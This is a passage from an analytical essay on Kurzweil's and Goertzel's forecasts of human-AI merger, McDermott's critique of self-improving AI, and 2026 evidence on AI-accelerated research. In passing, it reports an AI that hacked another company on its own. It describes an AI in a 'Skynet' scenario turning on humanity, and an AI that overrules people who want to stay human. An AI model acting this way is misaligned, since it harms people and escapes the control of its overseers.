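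In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read the 2005 book, since he cited only an essay from 2001. His more substantial reply, which he had already given in the talk that Chao and Aggarwal recorded, is that the human genome compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes, so the design of the brain must be far simpler than the finished organ. This is a good answer for building an AI on the brain's general plan, but a poor one for connecting a computer to a particular adult, whose brain has been changing with experience for decades. Kurzweil himself estimates that one person's neural connections contain 10^18 bits of information, about a billion times what the genome holds.

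AI has mostly advanced as Kurzweil predicted, but not by the method he expected. Today's systems came from training large artificial neural networks on huge amounts of data, which was the "from scratch" option on Allen's list. Kurzweil now says the advantage of such networks is that they "solve problems without understanding them". Their success supports step 3 but weakens step 4, because in 2005 he expected reverse-engineering the brain to provide both the AI and the knowledge needed to connect people to it. The AI arrived without that knowledge, and Kurzweil now expects superhuman AI to help engineer the connection.

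### Getting into the brain

Kurzweil envisions devices the size of blood cells, some of which would enter the brain, connect with neurons and link them wirelessly to the internet. In How to Create a Mind he supports this with another trend, that technology shrinks about a hundredfold in volume every decade. At that rate, width shrinks only 4.6-fold per decade, so a device a millimetre across would need a little over thirty years to become as small as a red blood cell. Linden thinks the spaces inside the brain are too tight for such devices to move through. Present-day implants, which mostly serve deaf people and patients with Parkinson's disease, are far less advanced than the devices Kurzweil describes.

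An error in the hardware estimates only delays the predicted dates, because the calculation assumes that the missing computing power will arrive through regular doubling. That reasoning doesn't apply to brain implants, since surgery does not become twice as safe every 18 months. If regulators want to know whether an implant is still harmless after ten years in the brain, they have to wait ten years, however quickly AI might design a better one.

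The calculation also assumes that researchers know what neurons compute and lack only the computing power to reproduce it. A model that leaves out something important will give wrong answers at any speed. Walsh, adapting a remark of Vinge's, writes that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. *Will our children become cyborgs?* reports Kurzweil's answer that if 10^14 calculations per second prove too few, computers will soon afterwards be able to simulate the proteins in every neuron. But researchers would first have to find out what all those proteins do.

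The same reviewer doubts that anyone knows how much a surgeon would have to change a brain even to double its capacity. He also wonders at what point the human brain would stop mattering in the combined system. Kurzweil expects the artificial part to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part by the time the link exists, which would leave the brain contributing less than a tenth of one per cent of the total.

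### His record, and the 2029 date

With so little data on steps 4 and 5, a reader has to lean on Kurzweil's reputation as a forecaster. Armstrong and colleagues checked the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They split them into 172 statements and gave nine volunteers the list in random order. A statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011. The volunteers made 531 judgements:

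| Judgement | Share |
|---|---|
| True | 27% |
| Weakly true | 15% |
| Weakly false | 14% |
| False | 32% |
| Impossible to classify | 11% |

One volunteer judged all 172 statements, supplying about a third of the judgments, but weighting the volunteers equally changed the results by only about a percentage point. A second group, which worked without random order or blinding, was harsher, rating 57 per cent false or weakly false. Assessments that Kurzweil commissioned gave him 127 out of 147, or 86 per cent.

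Armstrong and colleagues thought 42 per cent was impressive because many of the predictions were specific. One was that people would combine idle computers on the internet into virtual supercomputers with the capacity of a human brain. They were less impressed by the 86 per cent, which they took as a sign that Kurzweil does not learn much from his mistakes, and they advised trusting his model of exponential trends more than his judgement. That is a reason to trust steps 1 and 2 more than the later ones. The predictions were also ten-year forecasts, mostly about computers and their uses, so their accuracy is weak evidence about brain surgery in the 2030s. Kurzweil gives no margin of error for his dates, which Goertzel complained about.

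Kurzweil's 2029 date has held up well. He first predicted in 1999 that an AI would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges conversing with it by text could not tell it from a person. AI experts surveyed in 2018 still expected human-level AI around 2060. Kurzweil notes that the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved to 2029 by May 2022 and later moved as early as 2026, which put him "technically in the slow-timelines camp".

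In December 2026, Kurzweil's 2029 date is three years away, and AI systems already outdo nearly everyone at mathematics and programming. Whether he is right will depend on the version of his prediction. One version is his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that AI will pass a Turing test with unusually strict rules. How to Create a Mind makes a stronger prediction, that by 2029 AI would match people in every way in which they were still superior. AI's abilities are still uneven, so that remains uncertain. McDermott's criticism concerns the next stage, in which AI improves itself. Success in 2029 would confirm step 3, but people could still be as separate from their machines as they are now.

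### "Expanding who we are"

Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (November 2026) quotes Kurzweil on whether people can and should merge their brains with AI. He advises Subsense, a company that works on brain-computer interfaces, but he did not mention implants. He said that people had already put language and purpose into a machine, and that this was "a way of us expanding who we are". He added that expanding how we think is "the definition of humans".

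This makes merger partly a matter of definition. The claim in Kurzweil's books will be false if people don't have links to their neocortex that multiply their thinking by 2045. The claim in Fortune can't be disproved that way, because if building a thinking machine already expands the people who build it, step 3 is enough and steps 4 and 5 are unnecessary. Butler's claim that a railway train became a foot for anyone with a ticket had the same weakness, but it covered only people who rode the train. Kurzweil's "we" covers the whole species, so it implies that a shepherd who has never touched a computer has expanded who he is because engineers in California trained a model.

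## What did Goertzel add to the argument?

Goertzel was trying to build a general AI when he replied to Kurzweil and McDermott in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007), and that work shows in the paper. Besides answering McDermott's objections, he proposed a way of thinking about the future that doesn't depend on dates and a route to general intelligence that doesn't start from the brain.

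### Scenarios in place of a date

As Proulx summarises the paper, Goertzel thought AGI was too complicated and uncertain for long-range forecasts. He also thought Kurzweil should have given confidence intervals with his predictions, because people tend to be overconfident. An interval of "between 2040 and 2050" calls for different preparations from one of "between 2020 and 2200". Goertzel preferred scenario analysis, which means describing several specific futures in detail. He wanted AI researchers, technology commentators and leaders from business and public life to do this together.

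His futures fall into three groups. AI may improve in steady steps, research may reach a dead end, or someone may build an AGI that brings on a singularity. He divided the last group into six:

- **Skynet:** the AI turns on humanity, as in the *Terminator* films.
- **Kurzweil:** people and AI merge.
- **Sysop:** an AI runs the world much as a system operator runs a computer network.
- **AI Big Brother:** an AI keeps people safe and much as they are, and stops anyone from developing dangerous technology.
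- **Singularity Steward:** an AI holds technology back for a time so that humanity can approach a singularity carefully.
- **Coherent Extrapolated Volition:** an AI works out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, and acts on that.

Merger, Kurzweil's central prediction, is therefore one of six versions of one of three outcomes. In the other five versions, people and AI remain separate, and the versions differ mainly in how the AI treats people.

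This list is more cautious than Kurzweil's forecast, but it also commits Goertzel to much less. It covers progress, failure and upheaval, so almost nothing that could happen would prove it wrong. Planners can use it to prepare, but it gives them no reason to think a merger is more likely than the alternatives.

### Whose claim is it?

In the same paper, Goertzel reports that Kurzweil expects a future in which "the boundary between Us and Them is fluid, evolving and impossible to define". A reader could accept this as a fair account of Kurzweil's view and still doubt that such a future will arrive.

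The passage concerns the boundary in society, and it can be used to answer the fear that AI will replace humanity. People who have this fear picture two sides, one of which loses. If nobody could say who belonged to which side, the fear would be hard even to state. But this answer works only once the merger is well under way, because until then the two sides are easy to tell apart and one could still lose.

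Goertzel (2010) made a similar claim in his own name three years later in *A Cosmist Manifesto*, which sets out a philosophy of exploring and enjoying the universe. The first in its opening list of principles is that humans "will merge with technology, to a rapidly increasing extent", and that the divide between natural and artificial "will blur, then disappear". Most of the list came from Giulio Prisco, a physicist who had worked for the European Space Agency, and Goertzel edited and extended it. Cannon (2010), in *Brief Comparison of Cosmism and Transfigurism*, compares the principles with his own Mormon transhumanism and credits them to both men.

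Goertzel is firmer in the manifesto than in the paper but offers less support. He declines to repeat the evidence that minds will soon expand far beyond the limits of the human brain, and refers readers to *The Singularity Is Near* and to Damien Broderick's book *The Spike*. His plainest statement of the merger therefore rests largely on Kurzweil's case for it. He also names a wider divide, between natural and artificial, which a genetically engineered tomato blurs without bringing anyone closer to a machine. He expects only "some of us" to leave human bodies and brains behind, which would create a new division between those people and everyone else, as in Bernal's scheme.

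By the time Goertzel wrote his chapter for *The Transhumanist Reader*, edited by More and Vita-More (2013), he was expressing a hope that the whole human race would engage closely with AGI as it develops. Its arrival would then not be "us versus them", and humans and AGIs would move forward together, "inseparable on various levels". That is a more modest aim than making the boundary impossible to define, because two things can be inseparable and still easy to tell apart, as a modern city and its electricity supply are.

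### Parrots with thousands of teachers

Kurzweil expected AGI to come from copying the brain, but Goertzel proposed to start with talking parrots in *Second Life*, an online world where people move about and chat through animated characters called avatars.

Each parrot would have its own knowledge and habits. A learning program would infer the rules of language from how people used it in context, and the bird would have a built-in motive to use words correctly. The parrots would talk with thousands of people and benefit from the "wisdom of crowds". A parrot is a good choice because few people expect much from its conversation and many will enjoy teaching it. Goertzel also suggested humanoid characters, such as a baby, that would explore the virtual world and use language to get information that served their goals. He granted that these programs would lack the biases that human children start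 with, though unlike a child, they would have thousands of teachers.

Goertzel thought this could produce a capable AI before anyone emulated a whole brain. As the programs grew more intelligent, they would also become more closely integrated into people's social networks, so humanity might never have to decide what to do about a finished machine arriving from outside.

According to Proulx, Goertzel linked the outcome of the virtual-world route to the AI Big Brother and Singularity Steward scenarios in the closing pages, because both involve close interaction between AI and human society. But in both, the AI is also a guardian over people. An AI that grew up among humans might therefore end up supervising them, with the two groups still clearly distinct in society.

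AI did learn to talk from an enormous number of people, though in a different way. Those people were writing to one another, and most had no idea they were teaching a machine. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a 2026 discussion with the podcast host Liron Shapira, Goertzel pointed out that large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, had learned by processing the internet and had no life experience.

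If a parrot called a chair a table, it would have the chair in front of it and someone there to correct it. In the main stage of its training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of an existing text. Companies later pay people to rate the model's answers and train it on those ratings, which is closer to Goertzel's plan. But he complained to Shapira that they then freeze the model, so it no longer learns from experience the way a brain does. Users can talk to it all year without changing the underlying network, whereas the parrot was meant to keep learning from every conversation.

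Goertzel was right that learning from large numbers of people would lead to AI sooner than brain scanning would. His expectation about society has also partly come true, since many people now write, program and look things up with AI every day. But they first encountered language models as finished products, so AI evidently doesn't have to develop among people to become part of their lives. This weakens the case that AI needed to develop in virtual worlds for that purpose.

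Goertzel's recent work reverses the order of the old idea, so that learning from text comes first and shared experience afterwards. OmegaClaw, an AI agent that his colleagues built at his suggestion, combines an ordinary language model with a long-term memory of what it has done and what its user has told it. It can rewrite parts of its own code during a conversation, and occasionally disables itself by doing so. Goertzel says it is much less interesting when cut off from the internet.

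He also told Shapira that giving an AI good values is like bringing up a child. He answered the worry that a randomly chosen mind would not care about people by saying that his own children aren't random either, because he raised them in a particular way. That is a fair reply to anyone who reasons from random minds, and it is an argument for expecting kindness. But children who turn out well still become separate adults, so the comparison fits Moravec's picture of machines as humanity's descendants better than it fits a merger.

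### Transcension

Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, had already separated two ideas that Kurzweil treats as one. A singularity depends on the speed of technological change, while a transcension is a fundamental change in the nature of life and mind, however fast it comes. Goertzel took the word "transcension" from the title of a novel by Broderick and from the futurist John Smart. Technology might improve linearly, or even more slowly, and still bring about a transcension 10,000 years from now. Goertzel thought a singularity, which is one kind of transcension, was extremely likely, but most of his argument does not depend on it.

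Leaving out a date protects the idea from several of the objections to Kurzweil. If computing power stopped doubling next year, a dated forecast would fail, but minds could still eventually change in kind. Goertzel acknowledged that an undated claim also gives people little to check and little reason to hurry.

Goertzel expected experience itself to change. His precedent was the appearance of language, civilisation and rational thought, which turned the experience of proto-human animals into the kind people have now. He saw no reason to regard the modern mind as the final stage. But no proto-human lived long enough to become a modern person, so the precedent gives no reason to think that people alive before the next change will live through it.

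In 2004, Goertzel accused Kurzweil of downplaying how radical the change would be. He thought Kurzweil came close to concluding that mind and being would be totally altered, then at times described a world much like the present one "but with funkier technology around" and without death, disease or poverty. He suspected that Kurzweil wanted to avoid frightening ordinary readers. By 2007, Goertzel also thought Kurzweil was too sure of himself. The two criticisms are compatible, since a person can be overconfident about when a change will come and still underestimate how strange it will be.

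Goertzel continued the theme in *The Path to Posthumanity*, a 2006 book with Stephan Vladimir Bugaj whose subtitle includes "radical implications for mind, society and reality". The 2013 chapter is more specific about what people might lose. Goertzel follows the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who argues that the self is a compressed and distorted model that the brain makes of its own mind. Goertzel thinks that free will, as people usually imagine it, and the feeling of being sharply separate from the world are similar simplifications. An AGI with a different design might not make them. Someone who joined their mind to such an AGI, through a brain-computer interface or an upload, might stop making them too, and Goertzel calls this "the ultimate head trip".

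A person could stop feeling separate from a machine without the boundary between them having moved. Someone who has taken a hallucinogen may feel at one with the carpet, but the carpet has not become part of them. Goertzel could answer that the ordinary feeling of separateness is no better as evidence, because the brain constructs that too. He would be right, but then neither feeling can settle whether a person and a machine have become one system.

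If minds were going to change this much, Goertzel wanted to know which values could survive the change. He guessed that a rule as concrete as "be nice to humans" would not last in an AI that kept rewriting itself, and that abstract principles had a better chance. His candidate, "Voluntary Joyous Growth", asks an AI to maximise three things:

- **Happiness** comes first, but an AI that pursued nothing else might fill the universe with one mindless wave of pleasure.
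- **Growth**, an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns, rules that out. An AI could still painlessly dissolve unhappy or unproductive people and put better minds in their place.
- **Choice** counts against doing so, because it gives weight to what those people want.

This principle does not make choice an absolute right. When two beings want incompatible things, the AI should favor the choice that produces more happiness and growth overall, so a human who wants to stay human may be overruled. Goertzel also doubted that anyone could guarantee people the option of living on as they do now. He thought it was honest to admit this and try to persuade the public that the rewards were worth the risk. But as far as the principle succeeds, it works against a complete merger, because anyone who declines to join remains a separate human being. The boundary therefore lasts as long as somebody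 wants to stay human.

The essay also contains his most concrete proposal for removing the boundary between human and machine thinking. He called it the Global Brain Mindplex (a mindplex is a mind made up of other minds) and credited the wider idea of a global brain to Turchin and others. An AGI would gather the thoughts of everyone on Earth, combine them into new ideas and send those back, then repeat the process with the thoughts people had in response. This would not require surgery. In the 2013 chapter he compares each person to a neuron, which fires or stays silent depending on its surroundings and still takes part in what the brain does. He adds that a network of AGIs might become the "central cortex" of the global brain, with humans among its "additional processing units".

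### Twenty years of dates

Although Goertzel preferred scenarios, he has also given many dates. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, The New Atlantis (2009) reported, he recalled that he had called a 2006 talk "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity" and said that he now had seven years left. The ten-year estimate had always assumed that people really tried. In another talk from this period, he gave 2020 as the date for powerful AGI if there was a concerted effort to fund it, and said his own project, Novamente, could also achieve it within five years.

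Goertzel (2015) dropped the condition and widened the range in *Superintelligence*, a long review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI. The table shows these statements alongside what he said in 2026.

| When | What Goertzel said | Years implied | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Positive singularity in ten years, if people really tried | 2016 | The New Atlantis |
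| 2007 | AGI perhaps within our lifetimes | None | Proulx |
| 2009, talk | Seven of the ten years left | 2016 | The New Atlantis |
| 2009, article for the World Economic Forum | More and more technologists find greater-than-human AI plausible within two to three decades | 2029–2039 | More and Vita-More |
| 2013 | Singularity possible well before 2045 | Before 2045 | More and Vita-More |
| 2015 | Human-level AGI in one to two decades | 2025–2035 | Goertzel |
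| 2026 | Human-level AGI around 2029, perhaps 2027 or 2032 | 2027–2032 | Shapira |
| 2026 | Significantly superhuman AI 6 to 12 months after that, and "way superhuman" AI one or two years later still | 2030–2032, counting from 2029 | Shapira |

Goertzel's two statements from 2009 look far apart partly because one was a target for a determined effort and the other was a view he attributed to technologists in general, for an audience of politicians and executives. His memory has also shifted a little. In 2026 he recalled talks called "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try", but human-level AGI is a more modest goal than a singularity.

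Goertzel's 2026 estimates varied with the question. He agreed that 2029 was still a pretty good estimate for true AGI, though earlier in the same conversation he had allowed for 2027 or 2032. He expected a massive increase in ability within 6 to 12 months of AGI, then said it could happen faster, then said that a properly built AI would not upgrade itself at full speed.

Asked why 2016 had passed without AGI, Goertzel said that people hadn't tried, and that governments and large companies had held back until ChatGPT startled them. Shapira accepted this and asked how Kurzweil could have known that people would try exactly hard enough for AGI to arrive in 2029. Goertzel replied that Kurzweil's curves already included society's habit of funding a technology only after it has proved itself. This defends Kurzweil well but creates a problem for Goertzel, because if a trend can predict how hard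 people will try, it would have shown in 2006 that they were not about to make the effort his ten-year timeline required.

Goertzel's conditional forecast can now be tested. If the ten years of really trying began with ChatGPT's release in late 2022, they would end in 2032, the latest of the dates he gave Shapira.

In the 2013 chapter, Goertzel predicted an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration so striking that governments and industry would put far more effort into AGI, as they had into space travel after the Soviet satellite. He imagined a robot or a video-game character that could talk sensibly about the things around it. ChatGPT had much the effect he described, although it exchanged only text and had no surroundings to talk about.

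In 2007 Goertzel faulted Kurzweil for giving dates without a margin of error. In 2026 he gave a margin himself, though without a probability, and called Kurzweil "remarkably accurate in the big picture". Kurzweil's single date has so far held up better than Goertzel's early ones. One good date doesn't refute Goertzel's criticism, because without a margin of error readers can't tell whether a forecaster was skilled or lucky.

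### Amoebas or neurons

Goertzel also told Shapira about SL4, a mailing list of the early 2000s for people who could not be shocked by any idea about the future. Its members could easily imagine that, after the singularity, humans would be about as intelligent as an amoeba compared with a superintelligence, and he and Yudkowsky agreed on this. He still held something close to this view in 2015, when he endorsed Bostrom's claim that superhuman AI would differ from us roughly as human minds differ from a mouse or a bacterium. He argued that matter can store and process vastly more information than a brain does, and that evolution did not produce the cleverest possible thinker, just as it did not make the cheetah the fastest possible runner.

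This is hard to combine with the idea that nobody can define the boundary, since people can easily tell themselves from amoebas. Goertzel does not seem to have reconciled the two ideas directly, but his writings suggest two ways to do it.

One possibility is that the space between unaltered people and pure superintelligence fills up. A boundary can be vague even when the extremes are far apart, just as no exact number of grains turns a few into a heap. If the world also contained people with implants, uploads and every mixture in between, any line through that population would be a convention. This fits the manifesto's phrase "some of us". The boundary would be fluid for those in the middle, but unaltered people would be as far from superintelligence as ever. The middle might also empty quickly, because anyone who can add a little intelligence can probably add more.

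An enormous gap in intelligence does not by itself prevent people from being part of a global brain, since a neuron is part of a brain that is much more intelligent than it is. Whether people would resemble neurons or amoebas depends on whether the larger mind has any work for them.

Goertzel's view of who belongs to a mindplex seems to have changed. His 2004 mindplex takes in everybody's thoughts, but the one he described to Shapira is made up of superintelligent AIs. They would coordinate well because they can "swap brain matter as much as they wish" and don't depend on slow channels such as email or speech. Ordinary people do depend on those channels, so the direct exchange that holds this mindplex together also excludes them. Goertzel expected the AIs to care about humans if their makers design them well, but they could do so while remaining entirely separate from humans.

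A fast brain-computer interface could let people take part in the singularity, if there were time to build one. Kurzweil's dates leave sixteen years between human-level AI and the singularity, which Goertzel always thought was too long. On Goertzel's 2026 figures, AI would go from human level to far beyond it in eighteen months to three years, which is too short for a long safety trial of an implant. He expects the AI to hesitate to change its own machinery, and compares this to his own reluctance to upgrade his brain with a soldering iron. People would have more reason to hesitate, because the AI can test a change on a copy of itself first.

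In the 2013 chapter he lists brain interfaces and uploads among the technologies that "AGIs may help us invent". On this account, the machines would come before the merger. By that time they might already be far more intelligent than the people hoping to join them, and the merger could depend on whether they saw any point in it.

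## Does McDermott's criticism of self-improving AI hold?

Goertzel suggested in 2013 that machines could help people invent brain interfaces and uploads, but they would first have to become very good at inventing. Kurzweil expected them to do so by improving themselves. McDermott (2006), in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI*, objected that Kurzweil had given no good reason to expect this. McDermott accepted that machines could think, since he believed that the human mind is itself a kind of computation. Goertzel replied to him in 2007 in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity*.

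### Proof, scans and copies

McDermott complained that Kurzweil offers no proof that a singularity is coming. Goertzel offered none either, since he regarded the singularity as a hypothesis. McDermott is right to criticize Kurzweil's confidence, but nobody can prove a forecast about technology, including the forecast that there will be no singularity. A reader can fairly ask for a mechanism and some evidence that it is working, and in 2006 Kurzweil had a mechanism but hardly any evidence that it was working.

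McDermott next objected that scanning a brain would not explain how it works. Engineers could run a copied brain without learning how to build a better one, just as someone can photocopy a Finnish novel without learning to write one. A running copy would still help, because researchers could switch off one region at a time and repeat the experiment as often as they liked. Goertzel avoided the difficulty mainly by planning to teach programs in virtual worlds, which needs no scan. AI has since advanced without brain scans, so the objection now applies mainly to Kurzweil's plan to connect computers to people's brains.

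McDermott also argued that even a perfect copy of a person would not confirm that mental states are computational states. If a computer ran a copy of Kurzweil that told his jokes and defended his graphs, a sceptic could say that it behaved like Kurzweil but had no mental states. This seems logically correct, but it does not undermine Goertzel's argument. He defines general intelligence by what a system can do, and a machine that designs better machines does so whether or not it has a mind. The objection matters far more to anyone thinking of becoming such a copy.

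### The chain of minds

The fourth objection is that Kurzweil's argument for self-improvement is circular. He expects machines to pass human level because clever machines will do the research, but they can't do that research until they have passed human level. Walsh made a similar objection ten years later. He wrote that people who treat human intelligence as a tipping point assume what they set out to show, that humans are clever enough to design a machine that can start the process.

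Goertzel replied that people could build a mind, M1, which would build a better one, M2, which would build M3, and so on. The argument isn't circular, because people would build M1 through ordinary research. But it assumes that people can build M1, and in 2007 nobody knew whether they could.

Goertzel also used the chain to answer McDermott's last objection, that no known principle of intelligence supports improvement "without limit". Each mind needs to understand only enough to build the next. M1 doesn't have to know how M3 will work, and the people who built M1 may never understand M2. Goertzel compared this with the scientific community, which keeps extending its abilities although no scientist has a complete theory of how it does this. Newton could not have designed a particle accelerator, but later physicists could build on his work.

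Self-improvement therefore doesn't require someone to find a master theory of intelligence first. But the comparison with science is less helpful than it looks, because science has gained better instruments, better methods and many more scientists, while the scientists' own brains have changed very little. Walsh points out that average performance on intelligence tests rose only slowly over the last century, and that people get better at a task much more easily than they get better at learning. He thinks believers in the singularity confuse these two abilities. A program might become superb at proving theorems without being able to improve the algorithm that trained it.

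### How fast do the gains shrink?

Even if every mind in the chain can build a better one, the improvements may get smaller. Suppose M1 has an intelligence of 1 on some scale. If each new mind is 10 per cent better than the last, intelligence grows exponentially. If the gains start at 10 per cent and halve each time, each mind is still more intelligent than the one that built it, but intelligence never reaches 1.22. A chain whose gains shrink more slowly, to a half, a third and then a quarter of the first, falls between these two cases.

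| Gain at each step | After 3 steps | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, ... | 1.33 | 2.59 | 117 | None |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, ... | 1.19 | 1.33 | 1.56 | None |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, ... | 1.18 | 1.21 | 1.21 | About 1.21 |

After three steps, the two shrinking chains are almost impossible to tell apart. One can improve without limit, but it needs more than 600 steps to double. Working faster doesn't help the chain with halving gains. Even if it got through fifty generations in an afternoon, the last mind would be only 21 per cent better than the first.

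Goertzel's argument shows that the chain can continue, but not which row of the table describes it. To that extent McDermott's objection stands. But a singularity does not require improvement "without limit". Some limits certainly exist (Walsh mentions problems that no computer can decide, however powerful), but a ceiling a thousand times above human ability would still be high enough to change everything. Walsh sees no reason to think either that humans are near the ceiling or that it is far above them.

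He also points out that intelligence has no natural unit, and that growth that looks exponential on one scale is a straight line on a logarithmic one. So nobody can directly measure a 10 per cent gain in intelligence, but researchers can measure whether AI improves faster when AI does more of the work.

### METR inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and Anthropic is the company that makes the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. The team concluded that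 Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The main published measurement is an index that combines many benchmark scores. On that index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

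Faster progress is not necessarily self-improvement, since a company can also buy more chips. In the spring, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) considered a one-off jump in training compute as a possible explanation for the faster pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the present speed-up, although other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. Since 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, AI alone would make progress about 1.72 times as fast, which fits the estimate of about 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

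Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Unfortunately, that analysis is the part most relevant to the table above.

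The company's own account had been more modest. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR calculated from the private version of the same document that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, just under 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

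### From a doubling to a tenfold speed-up

Doubling progress may require much more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra (2026) derives this in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms. If the two normally contribute equally and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast (1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1). If algorithms normally contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

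Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work, L, and computing power for experiments, C. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to √(L × C). If C stays on its previous trend, doubling the rate takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

Cotra's last step is that ideas get harder to find. Researchers use up the easy ideas first, and faster progress uses them up sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. She thinks that after several months, researchers may need to work about ten times as fast as they would without AI. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

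Cotra's model therefore includes the shrinking gains that Goertzel's chain leaves open. Each new idea takes more work than the last, but AI has so far supplied the extra work faster than the ideas have become harder. That could continue for a long time or stop next year. Twelve months of data may be no more informative than the first three steps in the table, after which the two shrinking chains look nearly the same although only one has a ceiling.

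The tenfold figure also depends heavily on how much of a researcher's work AI speeds up. If writing code took half of her time and nothing could speed up the other half, even instant code would only double her output. The same arithmetic applied when Licklider timed his own thinking in 1957. A tenfold gain requires AI to help with nearly everything else too, including choosing which experiments to run. People's impressions of their own speed are also not very reliable. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them faster, but it had slowed them down. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) found that newer models seemed to be speeding programmers up, but that the trial method had become less reliable, partly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

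METR's tests of publicly available models show why the choice of experiments is an obstacle. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete, with length defined as the time a skilled human takes. According to *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026), this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024, for certain software tasks.

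The update also included tasks that can't be graded automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results weaken the case for a tenfold speed-up but don't rule it out, because Anthropic's internal models are stronger than the public ones, and a researcher who already knows which experiment she wants can get a lot of help from a model that couldn't have chosen that experiment itself.

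### Has the singularity begun?

By August 2026, several heads of AI companies were saying that the singularity had arrived, or nearly had. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI ("We are now, like, in the singularity"), Elon Musk, who had been making the same argument since January, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said instead that we are standing in its foothills. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) noted that Altman made his remark within days of an incident in which OpenAI's technology hacked another company on its own.

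These men sell AI, but they also see unreleased models that their critics do not. Their meaning is harder to judge than their credibility. Axios points out that no company has achieved full recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds more powerful successors with very little human guidance. People still choose the research goals, check the results and maintain the computing infrastructure. The process Good described has started but cannot yet run by itself.

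Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, doubts that AI on its present path will ever sustain its own improvement. Klainerman, a mathematician who works on black holes, distinguishes several things that people call self-improvement. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, using a method that humans had designed. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and keeps the changes that test well, some of which make it better at later rewriting. AlphaEvolve improves algorithms, including some used to train its own language model. Klainerman accepts these examples but argues that improving parts under human direction is very different from a process that sustains itself. He says chemists have made many of the components of life but can't get them to keep one another going as a cell does.

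The comparison with a living cell is a good argument against the claim that having all the parts of a self-improving AI guarantees that they will work together. It is a weaker argument against the claim that progress is accelerating, because progress can speed up while AI still depends on people. Although a cell that needed a chemist to keep it going would not be alive, an AI laboratory can double its speed and still need its researchers.

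Klainerman's other argument is harder to answer. Present systems improve at goals that people set, such as predicting the next word or earning a reward, and he asks what goal of that kind would have led a machine to invent calculus or evolutionary theory. Success with famous problems doesn't quite settle this. In November, as Williams recounts, a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, and independent checkers have verified the proof. It is perhaps the greatest mathematical result in a century, but people had chosen the problem in 1859. Goertzel's chain, however, may not need an invention like calculus at every step. If training the next model mostly takes thousands of well-specified improvements, machines that are good at those could go a long way before they needed such an invention.

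Williams defends a narrower scepticism. He accepts that AI is advancing rapidly and that machines could in principle do whatever brains do, but he suspects that self-improvement will be slower, and superintelligence more uneven, than proponents expect. He concedes that sceptics have a poor record of predicting what AI will be able to do. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with proven track records gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025.

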